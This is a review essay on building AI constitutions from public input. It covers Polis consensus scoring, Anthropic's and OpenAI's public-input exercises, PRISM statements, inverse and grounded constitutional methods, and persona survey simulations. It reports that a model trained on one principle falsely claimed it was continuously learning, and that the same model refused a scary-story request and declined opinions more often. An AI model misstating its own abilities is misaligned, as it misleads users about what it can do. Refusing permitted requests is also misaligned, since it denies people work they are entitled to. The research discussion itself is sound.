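Polis groups people by how they vote. It first compresses each person's votes into a position on a two-dimensional map, using a statistical method called principal components analysis, and then applies k-means clustering to the positions. In this case it found two opinion groups. The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

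GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s), taken over all opinion groups g

Here P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g agrees with statement s. The score is 1 if everybody in every group agrees and 0 if nobody in at least one group agrees.

Suppose the first group has 800 members and the second has 200. One statement is supported by 98% of the first group and 70% of the second, and another by 86% of each group. The first statement is more popular, with 92% support overall against 86%. But its consensus score is 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.69, while the second statement's is 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The cut-off in the experiment was 0.723, so only the less popular statement would have entered the constitution.

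The rule protects a minority only if the clustering identifies it as a separate group. If 80 people in the larger group all reject a statement that its other 720 members accept, agreement in that group is still 90%. If 90% of the second group also agrees, the statement scores 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 and passes comfortably.

Chance also affected which statements were selected. If all 38,252 votes went to the 275 surviving statements, each received about 139 on average, from roughly one participant in seven. A statement with 70 voters in each group and 85% agreement in both would score 0.72, right at the cut-off, with a standard error of about 0.05. The median score of all the statements was 0.70, so many were probably within one standard error of the cut-off, and a second sample of Americans could have produced a noticeably different list.

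Huang and colleagues also measured how divisive the statements were:

polarisation = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

An even split scores 1 and a unanimous vote scores 0. The median was 0.25, which a statement would get if, for example, 80% of people agreed, 5% disagreed and 15% passed. The researchers conclude that participants mostly agreed on how AI chatbots should behave, and that public participation could transcend partisan divides. The votes support the first claim for statements this general. Few people will vote against a statement that a chatbot should be honest or respectful, and the researchers note that people who agree on a principle may disagree on how to apply it.

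The consensus rule keeps what nearly everybody accepts and discards the questions that divide people, which are the ones a homogenised persona panel is most likely to get wrong. A thousand personas that all gave the same agreeable answers could produce a list much like the American one. Resemblance to a consensus constitution is therefore weak evidence that personas represent a population. Comparing personas with the anonymised voting data that the researchers published would be a more demanding test.

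### From 275 statements to 75 principles

The researchers used Anthropic's own constitution to decide how many public statements to keep. They counted 95 separate ideas in it and accepted public statements in order of consensus until these also contained 95 ideas. They wanted the two lists to be similar in length and density so that an unmodified training procedure would be more likely to work.

Three people then merged similar statements by hand and resolved their differences by discussion. For example, they combined statements that the AI should encourage the common good, inspire peaceful dialogue and help communities flourish together. Participants had voted on each of these separately, but not on the combination. The three merged statements so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people had submitted it, but the final list still has separate principles for being "as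 truthful as possible", for being as "close to the truth as possible" and for sticking to facts. The paper's record of the merging lists two statements about asking users for clarification next to the principle on accepting people of different races, ages and religions. This is apparently a copying error, and it prevents readers from tracing that principle back to what participants wrote.

The last step turned each rule into an instruction for comparing two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This changed most statements only slightly, but a rule that an AI should never do something became a preference for the answer that does it less.

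The seed statements influenced the final constitution more than the researchers suggest. They consider it unlikely that 21 seeds among 275 statements made a material difference, but nine of the seeds appear in the constitution almost word for word, either alone or merged with participants' statements. These account for nine of its 75 principles, and five of the nine seeds came from Anthropic's constitution. Participants voted for them, so they reflect public agreement, but they are weaker evidence of what the public would have proposed unprompted. None of the eight controversial seeds was included in nearly the same words, although a differently worded principle mentions conspiracy theories.

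### How the public list differs from Anthropic's

The public constitution has 75 principles and Anthropic's has 58. The researchers tagged each principle with a word or two, compared the tags and estimated that about half of the concepts overlap. The seeds inflate this figure somewhat. Anthropic's example of the overlap, the public principle on "freedom, universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination", is one of the seeds the researchers adapted from the company's own list.

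The public list emphasises objectivity more than Anthropic's does, with principles on giving balanced information, presenting all sides and preferring facts to opinion. It also covers accessibility for people with disabilities, which Anthropic's list does not specifically address. About 45 of its 75 principles describe behaviour to encourage, such as being friendly, creative or easy to understand, whereas much of Anthropic's list consists of things to avoid.

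The public list has no equivalent of Anthropic's four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures, and it does not include a seed statement in favour of respect for non-Western perspectives. Anthropic's last fifteen principles deal almost entirely with dangers to humanity and with an AI system's own desires, identity or wish for power. The public list covers these subjects in only a few places, such as a principle against controlling, ruling or leading humans. It also lacks Anthropic's warnings against appearing to give medical, legal or financial advice.

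The non-Western case shows how a sample from one country can overlook people elsewhere. Americans had little reason to prioritize foreign users, but people in other countries also use American chatbots. Huang and colleagues state that their result is unlikely to reflect the views of other publics.

### What changed when a model was trained on it

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the pre-training data, the human feedback on helpfulness, the training prompts and the random seeds. They also tested Claude Instant 1.2, a public Anthropic model at the time, for reference.

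| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge questions (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

Capabilities were essentially equal. The Elo scores come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the better answer at each turn, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution led by 22 Elo points on harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The researchers call this small gap "only just statistically significant". (The paper says here that people found that model slightly more helpful, which must be a slip for "harmless".) Anthropic's policy memo *Collective Constitutional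 AI* (2023) leaves out the difference in its summary, which says that people found the models "equally helpful and harmless".

The main result came from the Bias Benchmark for QA, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a short text does not contain enough information to answer a question about it. The public model scored as less biased than the Anthropic-constitution model on all nine dimensions: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. (The chart's description gives the number as eight but lists nine.) It scored as less biased than Claude Instant on six. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, which fits the principle on accessibility.

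This comparison does not show that public input itself reduces bias. The two constitutions also differ in length, phrasing and repetition, and with only one model per constitution, it is unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs. The lower bias scores may also reflect a tendency to avoid committing to an answer. That tendency helps on questions whose text does not settle the answer, and a separate test suggests that the public model declined more often.

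That test was OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with those of Americans in opinion polls. Both models were closer to liberals than to conservatives. The public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative than the other model of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues believe this happened because it refused to give an opinion more often, probably because of its principles on impartiality. So the model trained on principles from a cross-section of Americans gave answers less like those of Americans. This is possible because people can want a chatbot to keep out of politics while holding strong views themselves. This is another reason not to test personas only on political questions.

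The differences on contentious prompts were easier to see. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was not, while the other model replied that it had no view on such claims. When asked whether dogfights to the death should be banned, the public model answered yes because they are cruel, while the other declined to give advice on animal cruelty. Two of the researchers had written prompts to bring out such contrasts, so the examples show that these differences can occur but not how often.

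Some of them also show principles having effects that participants may not have intended. The public constitution favours the response that is "least scary", and the public model refused a request for a very scary story. Another principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed it was continuously learning. The other model said, more accurately, that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change with new experience. Training on such a principle can reward a model for claiming an ability to learn that it does not have, even though the same constitution repeatedly calls for honesty.

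No test directly measured whether either model followed its constitution, a gap the researchers acknowledge. They also didn't ask the 1,002 participants to judge the finished model. Instead, crowdworkers from a different platform compared the models. Bachmann and colleagues suggest a check that would fit here, which is to show stakeholders the answers a system gives with and without public input and ask which they prefer. If they prefer the answer given without their input, the process has failed at some step.

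### Majority rule, consensus and the missing guarantees

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Principles that most participants chose would govern the model in every conversation, including conversations with people who reject them. He points to disagreements between the two opinion groups over marginalised communities and over putting the common good before individual rights. He writes that the majority won on a number of divisive statements.

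That may be true of the vote totals but not of the constitution, since neither of the two statements he names is among its 75 principles. Huang and colleagues report dropping both the common-good statement and its opposite, that individual liberty should come before collective welfare, because the groups did not agree on them. They chose group-aware consensus partly to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", which is the closest they come to answering the objection.

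Caputo's concern still applies in a different form. If each group can block what the other wants, the constitution has no principles on the disputed questions, and the model handles them in a way that neither group chose. People who disagree with their own group are still bound by principles they voted against. Caputo considers letting people set the values of the AI system they use in daily life, since those exchanges are largely private, and mentions jury-style deliberation as another possible remedy.

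Bachmann and colleagues argue that the method offers no formal guarantees and does not draw on established results from voting theory, although choosing a constitution is a standard problem of electing several winners. Under group-aware consensus, a small group can keep other people's principles out but has no way to get its own in. Proportional representation would give that group some places for its own principles.

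Huang and colleagues do not reply to this directly, but they did consider an alternative that would partly address it, which was to keep every statement and have the training procedure draw on each in proportion to its support. They chose a cut-off instead to keep the comparison with Anthropic's constitution clean. They also concede that they weighted all principles equally, although some surely matter more to people than others, and that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

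Another remedy is to ask people about cases instead of principles, because people who cannot agree on what fairness means may still agree on a particular answer. Caputo describes a University of Washington project, funded by OpenAI, that borrows from the way courts use precedent. The researchers collected legal questions from an online forum and asked experts which facts, such as a user's age or location, would change their view of a good AI answer. A language model then varied those facts to create new cases, and members of the public judged AI answers to them. Caputo, who has since begun working with the team, wrote that nobody had yet trained a model this way.

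Huang and colleagues say they try to avoid strong claims that the input represents the will of the US public as a whole. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), to which the paper's first two authors belonged, was less careful in its announcement, which referred to "a representative group of 1,000 Americans". The evidence supports only the narrower claim that, after moderation and editing by the researchers, the list contains general statements that both opinion groups accepted, among Americans who already followed AI.

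### A Swiss charter and OpenAI's survey

The public can also react to rules that others have drafted. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) presents a family of open language models from a project led by the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich. The developers align the models on standard topics separately from controversial ones, for which they use the Swiss AI Charter. A survey on a finished charter like this can show whether residents accept the text, but it tells us less about what they would have written, because respondents cannot add a principle that the drafters forgot. People also readily approve of general statements, as the American votes show.

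OpenAI sought public input differently for its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an exercise of similar size. Its participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and had to be able to read English. For each of 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might differ, they ranked four possible answers and explained the ranking. They did not read or comment on the whole Spec. The earlier American participants had supplied general principles, while OpenAI collected material for contextual ones.

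OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with one another. It may also overstate support for the document itself. As OpenAI acknowledges, the ranker had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement could therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. Participants were also limited to four answers per prompt, three that OpenAI generated and meant to cover different realistic opinions and one from GPT-4o, so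 they could not choose a view that none of the four expressed.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as the value participants placed on recognizing indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method works better with large numbers of people.

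OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and declining others on grounds of principle or feasibility. Some of the accepted changes clarified ambiguous wording. Reviewers also considered risks that a participant would not see from a single answer, such as the use of a permissive rule for large-scale political persuasion. This concern is reasonable, but the company still makes the final judgement. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants, and it says it may have misinterpreted what they meant.

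### Who makes the final decision

Public input has so far been advisory at both companies. The model trained on the public constitution was an experiment, and Caputo cites an October 2023 news report that Claude still had its original constitution, written by Anthropic. In 2026, Bachmann and colleagues still described a field where a few people make most design choices centrally, and they suggested that a constitution might in practice come from a company board.

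OpenAI has at least one way for public views to reach its Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec an evolving document with a process for changing individual elements, and names collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in. But the Spec ranks its instructions by authority, and OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt publicly proposed changes to higher-ranked rules, especially those at the level of the whole platform.

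## Principles drawn from annotators' choices, reasons and statements

OpenAI and the Collective Constitutional AI team collected public opinion to write rules. Other researchers derive principles from existing records, including statements people wrote about AI behaviour, choices between model answers, and reasons annotators gave for their choices. These records are the obvious human standard for judging persona-written principles. But each type captures something different, and turning any of them into a constitution takes a good deal of interpretation.

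### The PRISM statements

PRISM, a public dataset from 2024, contains both statements and choices. In its survey, 1,500 people were asked to imagine "instructing an AI language model how to behave" and to describe, in two to five sentences, the traits it should always show and anything they did not want to see. They could also say how behaviour should change with context, for example between professional help and storytelling. Of these participants, 1,396 also talked to language models and rated the answers.

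The statements average 40 words, and the median participant finished the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) therefore read the statements as "top of mind" preferences. Someone who doesn't mention a value may still hold it, or may take it for granted because current models already satisfy it.

PRISM's participants were English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, including census-representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States. Coverage elsewhere is thin. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale mention one African country, two South American countries and one unidentified country in Asia, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 75 unless that figure refers to countries of birth and the smaller ones to countries of residence. PRISM is much better evidence about British and American adults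 than about anyone else, and its 1,500 participants as a whole are not a sample of any one population.

To map the statements, one researcher read all of them and labelled 400 freely. A language model then built its own list of labels, but these became too broad or repeated one another as it worked through more statements. The researchers settled on an existing list based on a psychological theory of basic human values, and added labels for human-like behaviour and for seeking relationships with users. The researcher marked each value in a statement as requested, rejected or mixed. A second person independently coded a tenth of the statements, and a language model coded the full set.

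Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement was moderate, at 0.49 between the two human coders and 0.51 between the main coder and the model. The second figure may be slightly too high because the main coder had seen the model's labels before her own full pass. The model also found more values per statement than she did. A comparison with persona-written statements would therefore need the same coder for both sets. Otherwise, personas could appear to want more things than people do only because a model coded their statements.

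The table shows how many of the 1,500 participants asked for or rejected some of the values Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded.

| Value | Asked for it | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 |
| Friendliness, help and care | 348 | 6 |
| Usefulness | 334 | 0 |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 |
| Safety from harm | 319 | 0 |
| Clarity and transparency | 291 | 1 |
| Prudence, such as admitting uncertainty | 276 | 0 |
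| Adapting to the user or situation | 183 | 17 |
| Human-like behaviour | 131 | 76 |
| Guardrails on content | 106 | 38 |
| Privacy | 30 | 4 |
| Influencing users' opinions | 12 | 265 |

Truthfulness is the only value that more than a quarter of PRISM participants requested. They very rarely mentioned privacy, the subject of the rule proposed earlier by Denise, the invented bus driver. If a fifth of a persona panel asked for privacy, each rule would sound sensible, but the panel would still be asking for privacy far more often than the participants did.

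The values participants disagreed about are a harder test. Some participants wanted to feel that they were talking to a real person, while others called the idea "very creepy" or feared that AI might replace human relationships. Some saw guardrails as protection and others saw them as censorship. Nearly everyone who mentioned influence rejected it, but some objected to a Eurocentric bias and others to a "woke/liberal" one.

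Differences between demographic groups were modest. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than other participants to ask for friendliness and care, and people with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had no hypotheses in advance and call these regressions exploratory, so the exact figures may not replicate. Still, with gaps of this size, most disagreement is between people in the same group, and homogenised personas vary too little within groups.

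### Different meanings of "truthful"

Most of the 729 participants who asked for truthfulness used a word such as "factual" or "accurate" without explaining what they meant. Those who did explain meant different things. Some wanted the model to present every side so that they could make up their own minds. Others wanted it to rely on reputable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller number referred to science, peer review or fact-checking. Many wanted it to say when it was unsure. A few wanted it to state unpopular truths and to "reject political correctness if it hinders knowledge".

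These demands can conflict. If a user asks about a fringe medical theory, a model that presents all sides would describe it at length, one that follows expert consensus would dismiss it, and one that resists political correctness might defend it. The principle "be truthful" doesn't specify which response to give. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't report how many people held each view, so the coded PRISM data can show that a persona panel lacks one of these meanings, but not whether it has them in the right proportions.

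Participants also attached conditions to their rules. One wrote that the model "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", and others allowed aggressive language only on request. The survey question mentioned context, which encouraged such conditions, but they still matter to the people who wrote them. Merging principles can easily remove them.

People's choices can also differ from what they ask for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a random 50 of the PRISM conversations and found factual claims in 12 of the responses, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. One participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the factually correct replies as propaganda. The sample is tiny, but it shows a difficulty for any method that infers principles from choices, since a person who sincerely wants accuracy may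 not be able to recognise it.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI starts with principles and uses them to choose between answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process. They look for a short list of principles c, with at most n entries, that lets a language model reproduce the annotators' choices as often as possible:

maximise agreement(annotators' choices, model's choices under c), with |c| ≤ n

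Their method has five steps.

1. A language model sees a pair of answers and the annotator's choice, and proposes several principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software converts the principles into numerical vectors and groups similar ones with k-means clustering.
3. The method keeps one randomly chosen principle from each group, which removes most duplicates.
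4. For each remaining principle, a model goes through the answer pairs and says which answer the principle favours, or that it is irrelevant. The researchers compare these verdicts with the annotators' choices.
5. They discard principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or don't help, rank the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions, and keep the top n.

The original tests are now mainly of historical interest because the models they used, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, have been superseded. The main human data came from AlpacaEval, a set of 648 answer pairs with four human judgments each. On the original choices, a model with a generated constitution did about as well as the same model told only to pick the better answer. This was a respectable result for the method, but it reveals little about the principles, because the model could predict these people's choices without a constitution.

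Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every choice in the dataset to simulate annotators whose tastes were the opposite of the model's. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices on 27% of unseen pairs without a constitution, and on 66% with one generated from 65 other pairs. In a larger run with 324 pairs for training and 324 for testing, the figures were 34% and 61%. This suggests the method can recover preferences that the model doesn't share, at least when they are this uniform. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

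The researchers also used PRISM to examine why two groups of participants, each born in a different region, differed from the average in their ratings of particular models. One group's constitutions favoured concise answers, while the other's often favoured detail. But the researchers had only 30 answer pairs for the first group and 80 for the second, and held none back for testing, so these findings explain the existing data but are not established facts about either region.

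A broader search for biases produced the principle "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity." Nobody is likely to propose this in a survey, but it correctly predicted 57.7% of the PRISM choices to which it applied, and it applied to nearly all of them. PRISM participants chose the long-winded response more often than not, whatever they wrote about clear and concise answers.

### Why choices do not settle the principle

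In the "flurk in my glooben" example, a model could easily propose "prefer the more detailed answer" in step 1, although the annotator was objecting to tone. The later steps may not correct this mistake, because that principle and "avoid a dismissive tone" both predict the annotator's choice.

More data helps only if it contains pairs on which the two principles disagree. Suppose annotators always choose the more considerate answer, and in 90 of 100 pairs this is also the longer one. Consideration then explains all 100 choices and length explains 90, so consideration should rank higher. But a model has to judge which answer is more considerate, while length is easy to measure. If the model misjudges consideration in 15 of the pairs, consideration predicts only 85 choices correctly and ranks below length. The test therefore favors principles that are easy to apply, whether or not annotators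 used them.

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well and that none can be proved to be the annotators' own reasoning. So even if a persona-written constitution predicts people's choices as well as an inferred one, neither has been shown to contain those people's reasons.

### Grounded Constitutional AI

The obvious remedy is to ask people for their reasons. Grounded Constitutional AI, by Bell and colleagues, draws half of its principles from written reasons in HelpSteer2 and half from the PRISM statements.

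After the rewriting, grouping and summarising described earlier, the method scores each principle from the HelpSteer2 half by how well it predicts the annotators' choices:

score = correct predictions / (pairs to which the principle applies + 9)

The added 9 penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that applies to one pair and predicts it correctly scores 0.1, while one that applies to 91 pairs and predicts 80 correctly scores 0.8.

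The PRISM statements have no attached choices to test principles against. A model splits each statement into separate principles, which are then grouped by proportionally fair clustering. The method ranks the groups by how close together their principles lie in the numerical space, which Bell and colleagues treat as a stand-in for consensus. Closeness is a weak substitute because a small group of people who happen to use almost the same words can outrank a large group who express a shared value in many ways. The fairness guarantee covers the full set of groups, so it no longer holds once the method keeps only the five tightest.

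The finished constitution's ten principles include one on "factual and accurate information". It covers the most common request in PRISM but leaves out everything that the people who made that request disagreed about. Another principle is about "a high level of intelligence and knowledge", a value that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found in only six of the 1,500 statements. Their coders may have classified similar requests under usefulness, and the principle may have come from HelpSteer2, but its inclusion shows that being in the constitution is not evidence that a principle was popular.

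Bell and colleagues compared this grounded constitution with one they generated by the inverse method from HelpSteer2 choices alone. The choices-only list is almost entirely about presentation, and several of its principles repeat the same requirement for detail in slightly different words. In the first survey, 41 of 51 US participants preferred the grounded constitution for their own use and 10 preferred the choices-only one. That 80% preference has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. The split was nearly the same for governing AI across the US population. On moral grounding, 43 favoured the grounded constitution and 2 the choices-only one.

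The result on consensus was less decisive. When asked which constitution a diverse community could reasonably accept, 25 participants chose the grounded one, 10 chose the other and 16 had no preference. The reported win rate of 71% excludes those 16. With them included, 49% of participants chose the grounded constitution.

In the second survey, another 50 participants each rated six individual principles, three from each list, without seeing either full list, and the preference disappeared. Both sets averaged above 4 out of 5 for personal agreement, and the clearest difference, on fairness, favoured the principles inferred from choices. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that people approve of nearly any well-meant principle on its own, as the American votes also suggested, and notice what a list lacks only when they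 can compare it with another. Approval ratings for single persona-written principles would therefore be very weak evidence that the principles represent anyone.

The surveys also cannot show that written reasons improved the constitution, because the grounded list drew on both the reasons and the PRISM statements, while the other list drew on neither. Participants who preferred the grounded list often mentioned facts, ethics, safety and fairness, subjects that PRISM participants raised more often than HelpSteer2 annotators did. The PRISM statements may therefore account for most of the advantage. A fairer test would compare principles from HelpSteer2 choices alone with principles from the same choices plus the annotators' reasons.

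The content of the lists did affect the models trained on them. Bell and colleagues trained a copy of a small model, Mistral-7B, on each list and gave both copies 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The copy trained on the grounded constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the other. The two scored nearly the same on general knowledge and social bias.

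The language model that rephrases and summarises people's words can also drop their conditions. The published summary prompt instructs the model to capture the general idea and not to highlight contextual details, which include participants' conditions, such as "unless otherwise asked". Bell and colleagues concede that the method inherits the model's biases and cannot guarantee faithfulness. The people who supplied the reasons and statements never saw the resulting principles, so a high score from the method does not mean that those people endorse the principles.

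### How annotators resolve conflicts

Choices also give some evidence about which principles people put first when principles conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* examines two public safety datasets, Anthropic's and PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair better fitted each of the 21 seed statements from Collective Constitutional AI, which served as the principles. When two principles favoured different answers, the one that favoured the annotator's choice won. The researchers then gave each principle a weight, much like a chess player's rating, that best predicted these wins. They used the same formula that preference models use to turn the gap between two scores into a probability.

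In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty had the highest weights. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech were near the bottom, though no principle took priority in every conflict. This part of the data was about avoiding harm, so the low weight on free speech does not show that annotators care little about it in general.

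When all the principles that applied favored the same answer, annotators still preferred the other one in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Calling these choices arbitrary, as the researchers do, is too strong, because an annotator may have had a good reason that is not among the 21 principles, or GPT-4o may have misjudged the answers. GPT-4o's own choices went against the principles' consensus less than 1% of the time, which is expected because GPT-4o also decided what the consensus was.

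The inferred order of principles also depends on what the researchers ask. PKU-SafeRLHF records which answer people thought was better overall, more helpful and safer. The order from the helpfulness judgements reversed about 26% of the pairs in the overall order, and the order from the safety judgements about 32%. The order from the model DeepSeek-V3 reversed only 16%, so it looked closer to people's overall judgements than their own safety judgements were. On Anthropic's data, the same model reversed 53%, about what two unrelated rankings would produce. A simulated annotator that matches people on one dataset may therefore match them poorly on another.

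### Wording and human preferences

How a principle is phrased also seems to affect how well it predicts choices. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 185 principles from earlier constitutions, statements by members of the public and psychological research. They had a small model, Llama-3-8B, apply each principle to 1,800 conversations in which people had already chosen between two answers. Averaged across the principles, the model picked the answer people preferred 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

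Some of the most predictive principles had almost no content. "Choose the response that provides the better answer" matched 68.5% of choices in the conversations about helpfulness. A principle's score therefore partly reflects the model's own judgment of what makes a good answer, and a more specific instruction can make its predictions worse. Principles against giving financial advice, or in favor of caution about medical advice, scored barely above 51%, so they don't describe what people tend to choose, though they might still be wise rules.

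Positively worded principles, which say what an answer should do, matched human choices more often than negatively worded ones. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe them as 27% more likely to match, but the 27% is an increase in odds. If a negative principle matched 55% of choices, a positive one would match about 61%. The researchers did not word the same principle both ways, so some of the gap may come from subject matter, since negative principles often concern caution and refusals. Principles about actions also did slightly better than principles about character traits.

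The pattern reversed when Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a model on Anthropic's 58 principles. The model improved most on negatively worded principles, such as avoiding aggression, and did worse than the untrained model on several broad positive ones about ethics and the good of humanity. The training conversations were about harmlessness, which probably favoured the negatively worded principles. Even so, the principles that best predict people's choices may not be the ones a trained model follows best.

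### What an annotator-derived constitution can claim

Such records can support the claim that particular people expressed something close to a constitution's principles, or that the principles predict those people's choices when a particular model applies them. Researchers chose PRISM's British and American samples to resemble the populations of those countries, so for these samples the claim can be extended to the population with some caution. The records cannot establish that the population would ratify the list, rank its principles in the same order or interpret them in the same way.

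The original statements are therefore a better standard for personas than any constitution made from them. A researcher could build a persona for each British and American participant in PRISM, ask it the survey's own question, and mix its answer with the human ones so that coders don't know which is which. The researcher could then compare what share of personas and people want each value, how they split over human-like behaviour and guardrails, what they mean by truthfulness, and which requests appear together in one statement. Small differences would mean little unless two human coders agreed more closely than they did in the 2026 study. The PRISM statements have also been public for about two years, so a model may have seen them in training, which would give it an advantage in the test.

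## Survey comparisons of personas with real respondents

Most evidence on how well personas stand in for people comes from surveys with fixed answer options. Researchers take a survey that real people have completed, describe each respondent to a model, ask it the same questions and compare the two sets of answers. For example, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gave a model an American respondent's age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party, and told it to predict that person's answers. One question was how much confidence the respondent had in the people running banks: a great deal, only some or hardly any. In another version of the prompt, the model gave a probability for each option instead of choosing one.

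Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) started this line of work with *Out of One, Many*, which found that a model given demographic descriptions could reproduce overall patterns in American political surveys. The simulated respondents became known as silicon samples. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found that models' answers were closer to those of some groups than others. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) warned that simulated answers can misrepresent how much opinion varies, both across a population and within its subgroups.

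The models in those studies are obsolete, but newer ones have similar problems. Personas can get the averages wrong, vary too little within groups, express beliefs that are too consistent with each other, and stereotype minorities. A panel of personas can pass a test for one of these faults and still have the others.

### Wrong averages

Chen, Zhu and Zheng tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on ten questions from the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries in their data. When the models chose one answer per respondent, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real distribution was 0.06 to 0.09 on the American questions and 0.23 to 0.38 on the international ones. When the models gave probabilities instead, it fell to 0.01 to 0.02 on the American questions and, for the three models with usable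 output, to about 0.04 to 0.05 on the international ones.

The models therefore estimated a population's opinions much better than they reproduced them when role-playing its members. Part of the difference comes from the task, because a model asked for one person's most likely answer will rarely choose an uncommon one, even if it can estimate how common that answer is. But a persona that writes a rule also gives a single response, so the weaker role-playing results are more relevant to persona-written constitutions.

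Chen and colleagues also compared the language models with a table that looks up the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American survey, the table predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly. The best language model matched it, and logistic regression, a standard statistical model, reached 62.2%. On the international survey, the table got 38.8% right, while the language models got 17 to 25% when they gave single answers and 18 to 28% when they gave probabilities. The language models therefore predicted individual answers no better than demographics alone, though individual accuracy is a poor measure of how well a panel represents a population.

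Comparing personas with a lookup table is slightly unfair to them, because their main attraction is that, unlike a lookup table, they can answer questions nobody has put to real people. The benchmark cannot test this advantage, since it needs human answers to score against.

The researchers took the demographics from real survey records, so invented details cannot explain these errors. Profiles written by a model can add further errors. In the election simulations by Li and colleagues, the votes moved further left as the model wrote more of each profile. This might happen because models invent political and religious details. When Amidei and colleagues had GPT-4o generate personas from a personality questionnaire, it described about 65% of them as centrist, 35% as progressive and 85% as agnostic, although the questionnaire had no questions about politics or religion. A model that later plays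 these personas will probably treat such details as facts about them.

### Too little variation within groups

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, told a small model, Phi-3-mini, to answer 193 World Values Survey questions as a member of one of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. They collected 500 answers to each question for each group. The personas brought the model's answers closer to the real group's for every group except liberals. But the model's answers already varied less than people's without a persona, and the personas reduced that variation further, sometimes to a single option.

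Chen and colleagues measured a related problem, the share of all variation in answers that group membership explains:

η² = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

The stereotyping index is the share of variance that a trait explains among personas minus the share it explains among people. In the earlier example of two age groups, age explained 80.3% of the variance among personas and 6.6% among people, so the index would be about 0.74.

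The most extreme real case was confidence in banks, where political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' answers but up to about 67% in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for people and 60 to 69% for models. A model that gives nearly every conservative the typical conservative answer both exaggerates the gap with liberals and erases disagreement among conservatives. The exaggeration therefore goes together with the common complaint that models flatten groups, although Chen and colleagues present the two as opposites.

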